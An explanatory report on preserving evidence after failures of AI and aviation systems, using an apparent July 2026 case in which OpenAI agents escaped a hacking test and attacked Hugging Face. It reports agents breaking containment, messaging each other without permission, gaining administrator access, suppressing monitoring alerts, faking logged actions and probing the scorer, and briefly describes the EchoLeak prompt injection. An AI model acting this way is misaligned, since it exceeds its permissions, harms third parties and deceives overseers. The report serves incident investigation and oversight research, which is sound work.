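# Evidence preservation and blame-free reporting after failures of AI and other safety-critical systems

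## What an incident investigation needs, and what gets in its way

Incident investigation means finding out why a safety-critical system failed so that the same failure does not happen again. It depends on evidence preservation and blame-free reporting. Evidence preservation means keeping records and objects complete and unaltered from the event until investigators have finished with them. Blame-free reporting lets people describe mistakes, including their own, without fear of punishment for honest ones. Aviation, medicine and rail have long had rules for both. AI companies, which needed such rules in the summer of 2026, have had less time to build them.

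In July of that year OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by taking actions with software tools, and OpenAI had intended to seal them off from the internet. They got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. At that point the company knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose it was. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the break-in to OpenAI's models on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

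### Evidence, reconstruction and account

An incident investigation involves evidence, an internal reconstruction and a published account. The evidence is whatever the event left behind. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the stored records of their inputs, reasoning, actions and results. Employees of both companies also had their memories. The internal reconstruction is the sequence of events that investigators infer from this evidence, and the published account is as much of that sequence as the organisation chooses to disclose. Damage to the evidence also affects the reconstruction and the published account, and someone who reads only the published account cannot tell where the damage happened.

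Evidence can disappear without anyone wanting it to. Computer systems routinely overwrite old logs. Engineers who repair a service may erase the traces of what broke it, as OpenAI's did in early July when a rebuild deleted messages that agents had been leaving for one another. Some records are false from the start. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts studied. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at the safety lab Redwood Research.) Investigators also need access to the evidence that survives. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

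A reconstruction can fail even when every record survives, because different organizations may hold the records. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face could not tell from the traces it had whose models were behind the attack, and OpenAI had not yet looked at its transcripts, which would have identified them. First explanations can also be wrong. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described agents fixed on finding the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

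A published account can be accurate in every sentence and still tell the reader little. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI's first statement omitted what data the agents had accessed and how long they had been inside before anyone noticed. It also noted that the two companies had described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was two days into its investigation and labelled its findings preliminary, so these gaps may have been due to ignorance. They may also have been deliberate, and an outsider reading the statement that week could not have told which.

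### Learning and liability

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or did something seriously unintended. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If OpenAI had caught its agents after they reached the internet but before they touched anyone else's systems, the July failure would have been a near miss. (Aviation law defines "incident" differently. In the EU's rules, it means any occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safe operation, including near misses.) Near misses can have the same causes as incidents, but they have no victim to report them. Hugging Face was the first to speak about the July failure. After a near miss inside a company, only the company's own people know there is anything to report.

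A safety investigation aims to prevent a recurrence and is kept separate from decisions about fault or liability. A liability investigation seeks to establish who broke a duty and what they owe. A prosecutor, a regulator or the lawyers of someone who suffered a loss may conduct one. Aviation rules state this separation explicitly. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the United Nations civil aviation agency's standard for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires safety investigations to be independent of and separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame. Under its definition of "causes", identifying a cause does not imply assigning fault.

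All this care is needed because the two inquiries need the same facts from the same people but use them for opposite purposes. Suppose an engineer saw an alert and took it for a harmless by-product of a test. For a safety investigator, this may be the most useful thing she could say, because it suggests that real alarms look like noise to the people on duty, which the company can fix. A plaintiff's lawyer would treat the same statement as an admission that the company ignored a warning. If she knows that both may read her statement, she has good reason to say less, or to say nothing until she has her own lawyer.

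The July incident has already produced a conflict of this kind. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it, partly on the basis of the company's own publications. He cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, a number the company had itself reported to Bonta's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has ruled on any of this, and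 OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes EU plans for formal proceedings against both companies over incidents they had themselves disclosed, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The California complaint will make company lawyers more wary of candid research reports, but that does not mean California was wrong to sue. People who suffer harm have a claim to redress, and the prospect of paying it is one of the reasons companies take precautions. Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open about them, and a court can order a company to produce documents that it would never volunteer. The threat of liability does not silence companies altogether. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August,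 when a lawsuit was easy to foresee. The threat's effect on how detailed such reports are is much harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell how much a company left out.

### Who has a reason to shape the account

Narrative management means shaping the record or the public account of an event to protect the organisation rather than to inform. An organisation can do this without lying, by choosing its words, what it writes down and keeps, and which dates an inquiry covers. OpenAI, for example, set 26 June to 13 July as the period for the outside investigators, although agents had begun misusing its systems in May.

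Wording is the easiest of these to see. OpenAI titled its 21 July announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The two companies were working together, and the text below the title is clear that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, but readers see the partnership first. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from the company, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta similarly criticized "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

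Bonta has a lawsuit to win, so his version deserves the same caution. Both versions fit the known facts. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but humans did decide to run them with reduced safeguards. Someone trying to prevent a similar attack would need to understand both facts, while someone trying to assign or escape blame needs only the one that helps their case. None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI set out to mislead.

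Different groups face different pressures. An engineer who volunteers a mistake may lose a promotion or the trust of colleagues, and has little to gain if nobody else noticed it. Managers often commission the internal review and set its scope, although their own decisions about deadlines and safeguards may be among the causes. A finding of operator error or unpredictable technology suits them better than one that implicates their budget. Real fixes can also slow work down. OpenAI wrote in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Communications staff have to issue a statement on the day when the company knows least, and they have reason to keep it vague because a later correction can look like a confession.

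The influence of lawyers is better documented, at least for cyberattacks in the United States. Legal privilege is the right to withhold communications made to obtain legal advice or prepare for litigation, and it can extend to technical experts if a lawyer hires them to help with that advice. So after a breach, a lawyer often hires the forensic firm and directs its work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others, reports that lawyers frequently told the forensic firm not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. They also limited the firm's direct contact with the client and restricted who inside the company could see its conclusions. They routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or law enforcement anything in writing, and increasingly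 told the firm not to write a final report.

The way courts decide privilege helps explain this. A judge deciding whether a report is privileged will consider, among other things, whether the company would have produced much the same document anyway for ordinary business reasons. A report that lists repairs for engineers looks very much like ordinary business. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, therefore advises leaving remediation out of the scope of the lawyers' investigation and paying for the investigation from the legal budget. It also warns that wide distribution, especially to business and technical teams, weakens the claim of privilege. So the features that would make a report useful for preventing the next breach also make it easier for an opponent to obtain.

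Shumaker, another law firm, argues that privilege is there to permit candid analysis, which opponents could otherwise take out of context in court, and not to hide adverse facts. Aviation protects its witnesses for much the same reason, but an aviation authority investigates in order to issue safety recommendations, whereas a privileged report may never reach the engineers who could act on it. Companies can address this by running two investigations, one for their lawyers and one for the business, and a court accepted that arrangement after a data breach at the retailer Target. Both investigations have to be real, however, and in another case that Debevoise cites, the judge saw no evidence that the second firm had done any work on the incident. The evidence from Schwarcz and colleagues about what lawyers do comes from interviews, which cannot show how many later breaches those habits cause.

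### Two remedies

Safety-critical industries respond to these pressures in two main ways. The first is to preserve evidence so that others can check the account. If the logs and transcripts are kept unaltered and someone outside the organisation can examine them, anyone who chooses convenient dates takes a risk. The second is to protect people who report, which makes them willing to supply information that no recorder captures, such as why an alert looked harmless or which check everyone had quietly stopped doing. Protected reporting can also get knowledge to the people who need it. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the alarm of 5 July.

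Investigators need more than preserved records to understand what those records show. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but still needed to question nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. Agent transcripts also contain little about why the people around the agents made their decisions.

Protected reporting has a different weakness when no records survive to check witnesses' accounts against. Memories are unreliable, and a witness with a grudge or something to hide can claim the same protection as an honest one. An investigator may be unable to tell the two apart, and a company can dismiss a report it dislikes as one person's impression.

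Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar pairing for cyberattacks. They would make the material from an incident response confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that forensic firms could again write down what went wrong and how to fix it. In return, they would require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis, so that it could not use confidentiality to hide the facts.

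## Securing the evidence after an accident: the practice of aviation and other industries

When an airliner crashes, the airline has the maintenance records, employs the crew and may reach the wreckage before any investigator. Aviation law therefore requires the airline, starting immediately, to report the accident, leave the wreckage alone as far as possible and keep its records until an outside investigator takes over.

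### The first hours

Part 830 of title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), requires an aircraft's operator, usually an airline, to report accidents immediately and by the fastest means available. The report goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The rule also covers certain serious incidents, even if nobody was harmed, such as an in-flight fire, a flight control failure, or a runway incursion that forces another crew to act immediately to avoid a collision. The operator gives the aircraft's identity and position, the pilot's name, the number of people killed or seriously injured, and the damage "so far as is known".

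When a foreign aircraft has an accident, ICAO's Annex 13 requires the country where it happened to notify the countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer. That country must not delay the notice because details are missing. An airline or a government can therefore report an accident without having to explain it, so it need not stay silent or give a premature account.

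Meanwhile, someone has to protect the evidence at the site, because ice on a wing melts, rain washes out marks on the ground, and people take souvenirs. Chapter 3 of Annex 13 makes the country where the accident happened responsible for this and for keeping the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it. Safe custody means protection against further damage, unauthorised access, pilfering and deterioration. The country must also photograph or otherwise record any evidence that might disappear. Article 13 of the European Union's Regulation 996/2010 uses almost the same words and adds that nobody may alter the site, take samples or move the wreckage before the investigators arrive, except for safety reasons, to help the injured, or with permission from the authorities in control of the site. It also requires anyone involved to preserve documents and recordings, and in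 particular to prevent the erasure of recorded cockpit conversations and alarms after the flight.

Section 830.10 of the US rules allows people to disturb wreckage, mail or cargo before the NTSB takes custody only as far as necessary to free someone injured or trapped, to protect the wreckage from further damage, or to protect the public from injury. Before moving anything, they should, where possible, sketch, describe and photograph its original position and condition, along with any significant impact marks. When another country has asked for the wreckage to stay undisturbed, Annex 13 also allows people to recover animals, mail and valuables, and to clear an obstruction to air navigation or other transport.

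The same US section requires the operator to preserve all recordings and all records about the aircraft's operation, maintenance and crew until the NTSB takes or releases them. The operator must also retain "all records, reports, internal documents, and memoranda dealing with the accident or incident" until the NTSB says otherwise. This last duty covers what the airline's own staff write about the accident afterwards. It does not require anyone to write such documents, so it would not stop a lawyer from advising staff to put nothing in writing.

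Once investigators arrive, the investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the flight recorders. Annex 13 allows only qualified people to handle the recorders and calls for their contents to be read out without delay. It recommends that investigators keep only copies of documents where possible. Governments must direct anyone who asks the investigators for a record to its original source, if that source still has it. A litigant who wants an airline's maintenance log then has to get it from the airline, which keeps the safety investigation from becoming a store of evidence for lawsuits.

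Investigators also need to collect witness accounts promptly, because witnesses scatter and forget. In the US, each crew member who is physically able must write a statement of the facts as they appeared to them. The statement is submitted with the operator's report, which is due within ten days of an accident, so the employer is likely to see it. British investigators have firmer powers under *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018). They may record an interview however they think appropriate, require a witness to sign a declaration that a statement is true, and keep evidence until the investigation ends.

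The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when they held it, and what they did to it. For a flight recorder, it would list who removed it from the aircraft, who carried it to the laboratory and who opened it there, with the time of each step. If the record has a gap, anyone who dislikes the findings can suggest that someone tampered with the recorder during that time.

The chain of custody is most at risk when police or prosecutors want the same object as the safety investigators. The police or prosecutors may need unbroken custody for a trial, while the investigators need to open the object. ICAO suggests that an official of the judicial authority personally carry the recordings to where they will be read out, or accompany the wreckage and be present at any examination that alters it. The investigators can then work without the judicial authority losing custody.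 Once the investigation no longer needs an item, the authorities must release it.

### What the recorders capture, and what they erase

Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. The voice recorder stores radio traffic and cockpit sounds, including those picked up by an area microphone, which is usually in the overhead panel between the pilots.

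Investigators use the sounds on a cockpit voice recorder as well as the speech. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) lists engine noise, stall warnings, landing gear movement and assorted "clicks and pops". Investigators can use these to work out engine speed or when a system failed. The conversation helps show what the pilots believed was happening, how they divided the work and whether they were tired or distracted. The data recorder might show that a crew descended towards the wrong runway, but not that they thought it was the right one.

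Both recorders keep their data on memory chips inside an armoured, insulated capsule, generally near the tail, where crash damage tends to be lightest. Designers must show that the capsule can withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. An attached beacon helps searchers find it under water.

Protecting a recording from a crash is easier than protecting it from being overwritten. Each recorder has a fixed amount of memory, and once it is full, new data replaces the oldest. US rules have long required data recorders to hold at least 25 hours, but required only two hours for voice recorders. The first voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. A voice recorder runs for as long as the aircraft has power. In a catastrophic crash the power fails, the recorder stops, and the last two hours are preserved. After an emergency that ends in a normal landing,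 the recorder keeps running and can record over the emergency unless somebody shuts down the aircraft or pulls the recorder's circuit breaker in time. A two-hour recorder therefore works worst after near misses, when the crew are alive and the aircraft may be on its next flight before anyone realises how serious the event was.

### Flight 1282: a lost recording and a record nobody made

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that could otherwise hold an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely back at Portland. The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that the four bolts that should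 have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

The airline's manual required crews to pull the circuit breakers of both recorders as soon as possible after securing the aircraft. This crew did not, and by the time maintenance staff did, the audio recorder had overwritten the whole flight. The surviving audio begins at 18:31, about an hour and twenty minutes after the blowout. Because the recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, someone would have had to stop it by about 19:10 to save the moment the plug came off. Two days after the accident, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the NTSB chair, Jennifer Homendy, had said there was "nothing" on the recorder, although it still held two hours of sound from after the flight.

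The loss mattered, though it did not change the main finding. During the emergency, the captain and a flight attendant tried several times to speak over the interphone and could not. The NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise prevented them, so it could not say whether the solution was to change equipment, procedures or training. It had better evidence about the blowout itself. The flight data recorder yielded about 68 hours of data. The aircraft also carried a quick access recorder, which airlines install for their own monitoring and no US rule requires. It covered the accident flight and the eight before it. Boeing engineers used its acceleration measurements to show how the bumps of ordinary flying could momentarily reduce the effective weight of the 63-pound plug to about 25 pounds, which helped explain how it had worked its way upwards.

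Boeing's missing paperwork was a different kind of failure. In September 2023, Boeing staff at the factory in Renton, Washington, removed the bolts and opened the door plug so that contractors could replace faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for reassembly and the inspections to follow. An investigator who cannot find such a record has to consider whether someone lost it, hid it or never wrote it. Boeing's system still held records of 62 other times that staff had opened or removed one of these plugs, on 28 aircraft. The NTSB concluded that whoever opened this one had never created a removal record.

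Investigators pieced together much of what happened from other traces. In the factory's tracking system, a senior manager had noted on 17 September that if the plug had to come out, someone must first write a removal record. An entry at seven the next morning quoted the door team's manager saying that a mechanic was opening the door. Badge logs placed the manager and four door workers at the fuselage that morning. On the evening of 19 September, one employee texted another a photograph of the cabin interior that happened to show the plug closed with no bolts in the three visible places. Faint outlines of washers on the metal showed that the bolts had once been there, but the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused if they had been in place when the plug tore away.

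None of this showed who had opened or closed the plug. The door manager said he did not remember asking anyone to open it, and nobody the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had done the work. The one worker with real experience of these plugs was on leave on both days. Without a name, the NTSB could not determine whether the person responsible had enough training to understand why the record mattered. In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told reporters that the company knew its "move crew" had closed the plug, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because of the disclosure. But at a later hearing she agreed that the interviews did not identify anyone.

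The removal record would have been useful evidence, but its main purpose was to prevent such accidents. Without it, nothing prompted anyone to inspect the closed plug. The inspector who gave the final sign-off for work in that area told investigators she had checked that the listed steps were signed, which did not involve looking at the aircraft. The instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long, and more of those pages covered exceptions than the rule. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and weak enforcement by the FAA as a contributing factor.

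The voice recording would have survived if the recorder had held more audio or if someone had pulled the circuit breaker sooner. Neither measure would have produced the removal record, because nobody had created one, and section 830.10 only requires the preservation of records that exist. Boeing has since rewritten the instruction and now allows only staff who have completed extra training to create removal records.

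### From two hours to 25

The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018, including that of Flight 1282, as hampered by overwritten voice recordings. Ten of the 22 concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. In the most serious of these, two aircraft can nearly collide and then both fly on. This happened at Austin, Texas, in February 2023, and both aircraft's voice recorders overwrote the event. The NTSB had asked for longer recordings after an earlier case, in July 2017, when an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, passing over aircraft waiting below. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recording had been overwritten. The NTSB still identified several safety problems but had no direct evidence of what the pilots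 had thought they were looking at.

One remedy is to have someone stop the recorder. In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to require this of operators, but the FAA only issued a notice advising it. After flight 1282 the NTSB asked again for a requirement, this time covering ground staff as well as pilots. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) traces a safety alert of July 2026 to that request. In the alert, which is not binding, the FAA (2026) recommends that operators' manuals tell staff to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after a reportable event. It suggests putting the instruction in the flight, maintenance and dispatch manuals so that the task does not depend on a tired flight crew alone. By then, Alaska Airlines had already made its dispatchers and maintenance controllers share the task, and the NTSB thought this would probably have saved the recording from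 flight 1282.

The other remedy, a longer recording, depends less on anyone's memory. Europe has required 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft above 27 tonnes since 2021. In May 2024 the US Congress set dates for airliners to have them, and the FAA added smaller aircraft in a final rule of 2 February 2026. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice issued in August 2026, sets out the timetable, which applies to aircraft that already have to carry a voice recorder.

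| Aircraft | US date for a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| New airliners, and other new transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | Manufacture on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27 tonnes or more, with 29 or fewer seats | Manufacture on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below 27 tonnes | Manufacture on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | Replacement by 16 May 2030 |

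Cost explains part of the delay. On a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a two-hour one. Replacing a working recorder means buying a whole unit for about $25,000, and the FAA estimated that doing this across the existing fleet would cost about $582 million. The NTSB thought the FAA had counted too many aircraft, 23,300 compared with its own total of 13,500. FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline for smaller aircraft* (2026) reports the FAA's reply that the lower figure left out cargo aircraft and some small passenger types. The FAA did not require replacement in its rule, partly because Congress had already ordered it for airliners.

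Many airliners can therefore keep flying with two-hour recorders until 2030, and pulling the circuit breaker still matters for preserving their recordings. It will matter somewhat even after that, because an aircraft that stays in service can fill a 25-hour recorder before anyone reports the event. Three of the 22 cases on the NTSB's list involved late notification.

A ship's voyage data recorder, the counterpart of an aircraft's flight recorder, stores data such as the ship's position, radar picture and conversation on the bridge. The *Preservation of evidence* article of the European Union's directive on marine accident investigation requires governments to ensure that the parties to an accident "make every effort" to save charts, log books and recordings from before, during and after the accident, and to prevent anyone from overwriting or altering them. This duty is softer than aviation's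 ban on disturbing a site, presumably because a crew may be trying to keep a damaged ship afloat.

### The pilots' objection

A cockpit voice recorder records pilots at work throughout a flight, and 37 of the 114 submissions on the FAA's proposed 25-hour rule raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions and individual pilots feared that recordings would be leaked and that airlines, courts or prosecutors would use them against crews. The Independent Pilots Association said that some countries already used recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13. Several commenters pointed out that a 25-hour recording includes earlier flights unrelated to the accident, which exposes their crews to scrutiny they would not otherwise face.

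Some also objected on safety grounds. Airlines train pilots to speak up, question each other and admit confusion, they argued, but a pilot who expects an employer to hear and perhaps misread every remark may say less, and that silence could cause an accident. This is plausible, but the FAA's discussion of the objection cites no study on either side. Europe, which has had 25-hour recorders for five years, would be a reasonable place to look for one.

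Pilots get limits on the use of the recordings in return for being recorded. US regulations forbid the FAA from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. Annex 13 reserves them for accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. It also requires governments to keep the audio itself from the public. An investigation report may quote a transcript only where it is relevant to the analysis.

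The FAA concluded that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings under its control, and said it knew of no report that it had ever misused one. But after an investigation the recorder goes back to its owner or operator, often the airline that employs the pilots, and the FAA says it has no authority over what happens to the recording then. It advised people with concerns about that to raise them with the airlines.

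## Capturing the evidence of an AI failure

Airliners carry recorders designed for accident investigators, but AI companies mostly keep logs for other purposes, such as fixing bugs, spotting intruders and billing customers. Different teams may decide what each log contains and how long to keep it. After a failure, an investigator first has to find out which records exist, and some of the most useful will exist only if somebody chose in advance to keep them.

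### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

Activity logs record everything that goes into and comes out of the model and the software around it. Investigators need the exact input because a model responds to more than the user's request. Its context window, the text it works from at a given moment, also includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and anything the agent has fetched from web pages, files or other tools. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt. An investigator with only the users' messages could not have seen that change.

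The logs should also include the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show that an agent misread its task, or that it recognised a rule and broke it anyway. Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators have to check it against what the agent did.

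Investigators need system documentation that identifies the model's exact version, its settings and the changes between versions. For a serious incident, they may also need access to the model itself, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves). In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. Testing such an explanation requires a record of every change.

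Information about tools includes their versions, what they allowed the agent to do, the errors they returned and their state before and after the agent used them. Suppose a customer service agent gives a customer generic advice instead of checking her order because the order database has received too many requests and is refusing new ones. Without the tool's log, investigators could mistake this for carelessness by the agent. They can also compare the log with the agent's transcript, since the two are records of the same action written by different software.

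Investigators also need to know what the agent's permissions let it reach and whose credentials it used. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for Artifactory, a store of software packages that it hosted for them. A log entry made under a shared credential does not identify which agent acted.

Human decisions do not fit neatly into any of these categories. On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 7 July someone approved restarting the experiments after an outage. To understand either decision, an investigator would need to know who made it, what information they had and what they thought they were approving, none of which is in an agent's transcript.

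Public information usually falls far short of this list. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had misidentified the hidden text as a user's request or had identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. These failures may need different repairs. To tell them apart, investigators would need the logged email and prompts, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

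### What disappears first

The order of volatility is the rule that investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first. In computer forensics, this order has long run from a machine's working memory to archived copies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an order for AI systems. The table follows it from the most fragile evidence to the most durable.

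| Evidence | What it can show | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | The model's internal state as it responded | The same or the next request overwrites it |
| Context window | The exact input | It vanishes with the request unless software logs it |
| Network and tool traffic | What the agent sent and received | It passes unrecorded unless capture is already running |
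| Memory of the servers running the agent | The state of the surrounding software | A restart clears it |
| Serving logs | Requests, responses and how the system routed them | Nobody enabled logging, or the retention period ends |
| Documents the model can look up | The information available to it | Staff add, remove or reorganise documents |
| Saved action records and agent memory | The sequence of actions | The software never recorded them, or later work changes them |
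| Weights and saved versions of the model | Which model acted | The developer deletes or replaces the version |
| Training data and its history | Where a behaviour came from | The developer keeps it but does not share it |

Settings and permissions would belong somewhere in the middle of the collection order, because engineers change them while responding to the incident. A human approval given by email may stay on record for years, while one given by phone may leave no record after the call ends.

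The evidence in the first three rows of the table is usually gone before anyone knows an incident has happened, so a company has to arrange beforehand to capture it. Even then, current tools mostly cannot recover the chips' working memory.

What investigators can collect also depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose AI agent, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer has white-box access to the weights and training data, and can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access to its own logs, prompts, documents and tool records. It can show that its documents alone do not reproduce the behaviour, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator with black-box access sees only inputs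 and outputs. It can establish that the agent repeatedly gave harmful advice, but not why, and the developer has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

The evidence that lasts longest is often the hardest for the injured party to get. In July, OpenAI had white-box access to its own agents, while Hugging Face had only the traces the agents had left on its servers. Wijk and colleagues had partial access. They could read the agents' reasoning but could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, and it preserved the weights, but it also prevented outsiders from testing them.

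Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to first establish their level of access, since it limits what their report can claim. Investigators should then collect the most fragile evidence within reach, record its custody, and ask the developer early for whatever they lack. Nobody has yet tested this proposal across a set of real investigations.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Even if a company still has the model and the exact input, running it again may not reproduce the original output. A language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random from a list of likely candidates, and one different pick changes the text on which every later pick depends. If an agent makes 200 decisions and would repeat each of them 99% of the time, a rerun would follow the whole original path only about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13).

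Engineers can make the random picks repeatable by saving the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. This helps only if everything else stays the same, and a website may have changed its pages since the original run, or the developer may have updated the model without announcing it. In July the agents were also reacting to one another's messages, so rerunning one agent alone would have left out much of what influenced it.

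A model's settings can affect whether a failure recurs more than chance does. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation the agents had been taking. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. An investigator who had rerun the models with that setup might have seen nothing wrong and mistakenly concluded that the original report was exaggerated.

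Rerunning a model is better for estimating how often a behaviour occurs under known conditions than for re-enacting a particular event. Even an estimate requires knowing which model to run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Without that link, a regulator testing a model through its public interface has to assume that it is still the model that caused the harm.

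### How long to keep the logs

The July incident shows how far back an investigator may need to look. The table shows how long before the 19 July alert earlier events in OpenAI's timeline occurred.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First known case of an agent writing a file to Artifactory | 90 |
| 12 May | First message from one agent to others | 68 |
| 26 May | Agents first reach outside systems through Artifactory | 54 |
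| 17 June | First confirmed two-way exchange on a second Artifactory server | 32 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory | 23 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again after a rebuild | 11 |

On 19 July, logs kept for 30 days would have gone back only to 19 June. Investigators would have seen the agents take administrator control on 26 June, but not the first outside access a month earlier or the messages that preceded it. They could reasonably have concluded that the trouble began with a software flaw in late June, although agents had been cooperating without permission since May. OpenAI evidently kept some records longer, because it can date the first file to the minute.

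Saving the logs at an earlier warning would have helped, though perhaps not enough. At the 27 June alert, 30-day logs would have gone back only to 28 May, two days after the first outside access. If the team that noticed the agents' messages around 26 May had saved the logs then, 30 days of logs would have covered everything in the table up to that point except the 20 April file.

A company therefore has to keep its logs for at least as long as a failure might go unnoticed, which it cannot know in advance. Even afterwards, its estimate of that period can change. According to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, which Willison (2026) drew on in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, an agent discovered on 8 May that it could write files to Artifactory. The company's technical report, published later in August, lists the file from 20 April, which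 lengthens the necessary retention period from 72 days to 90.

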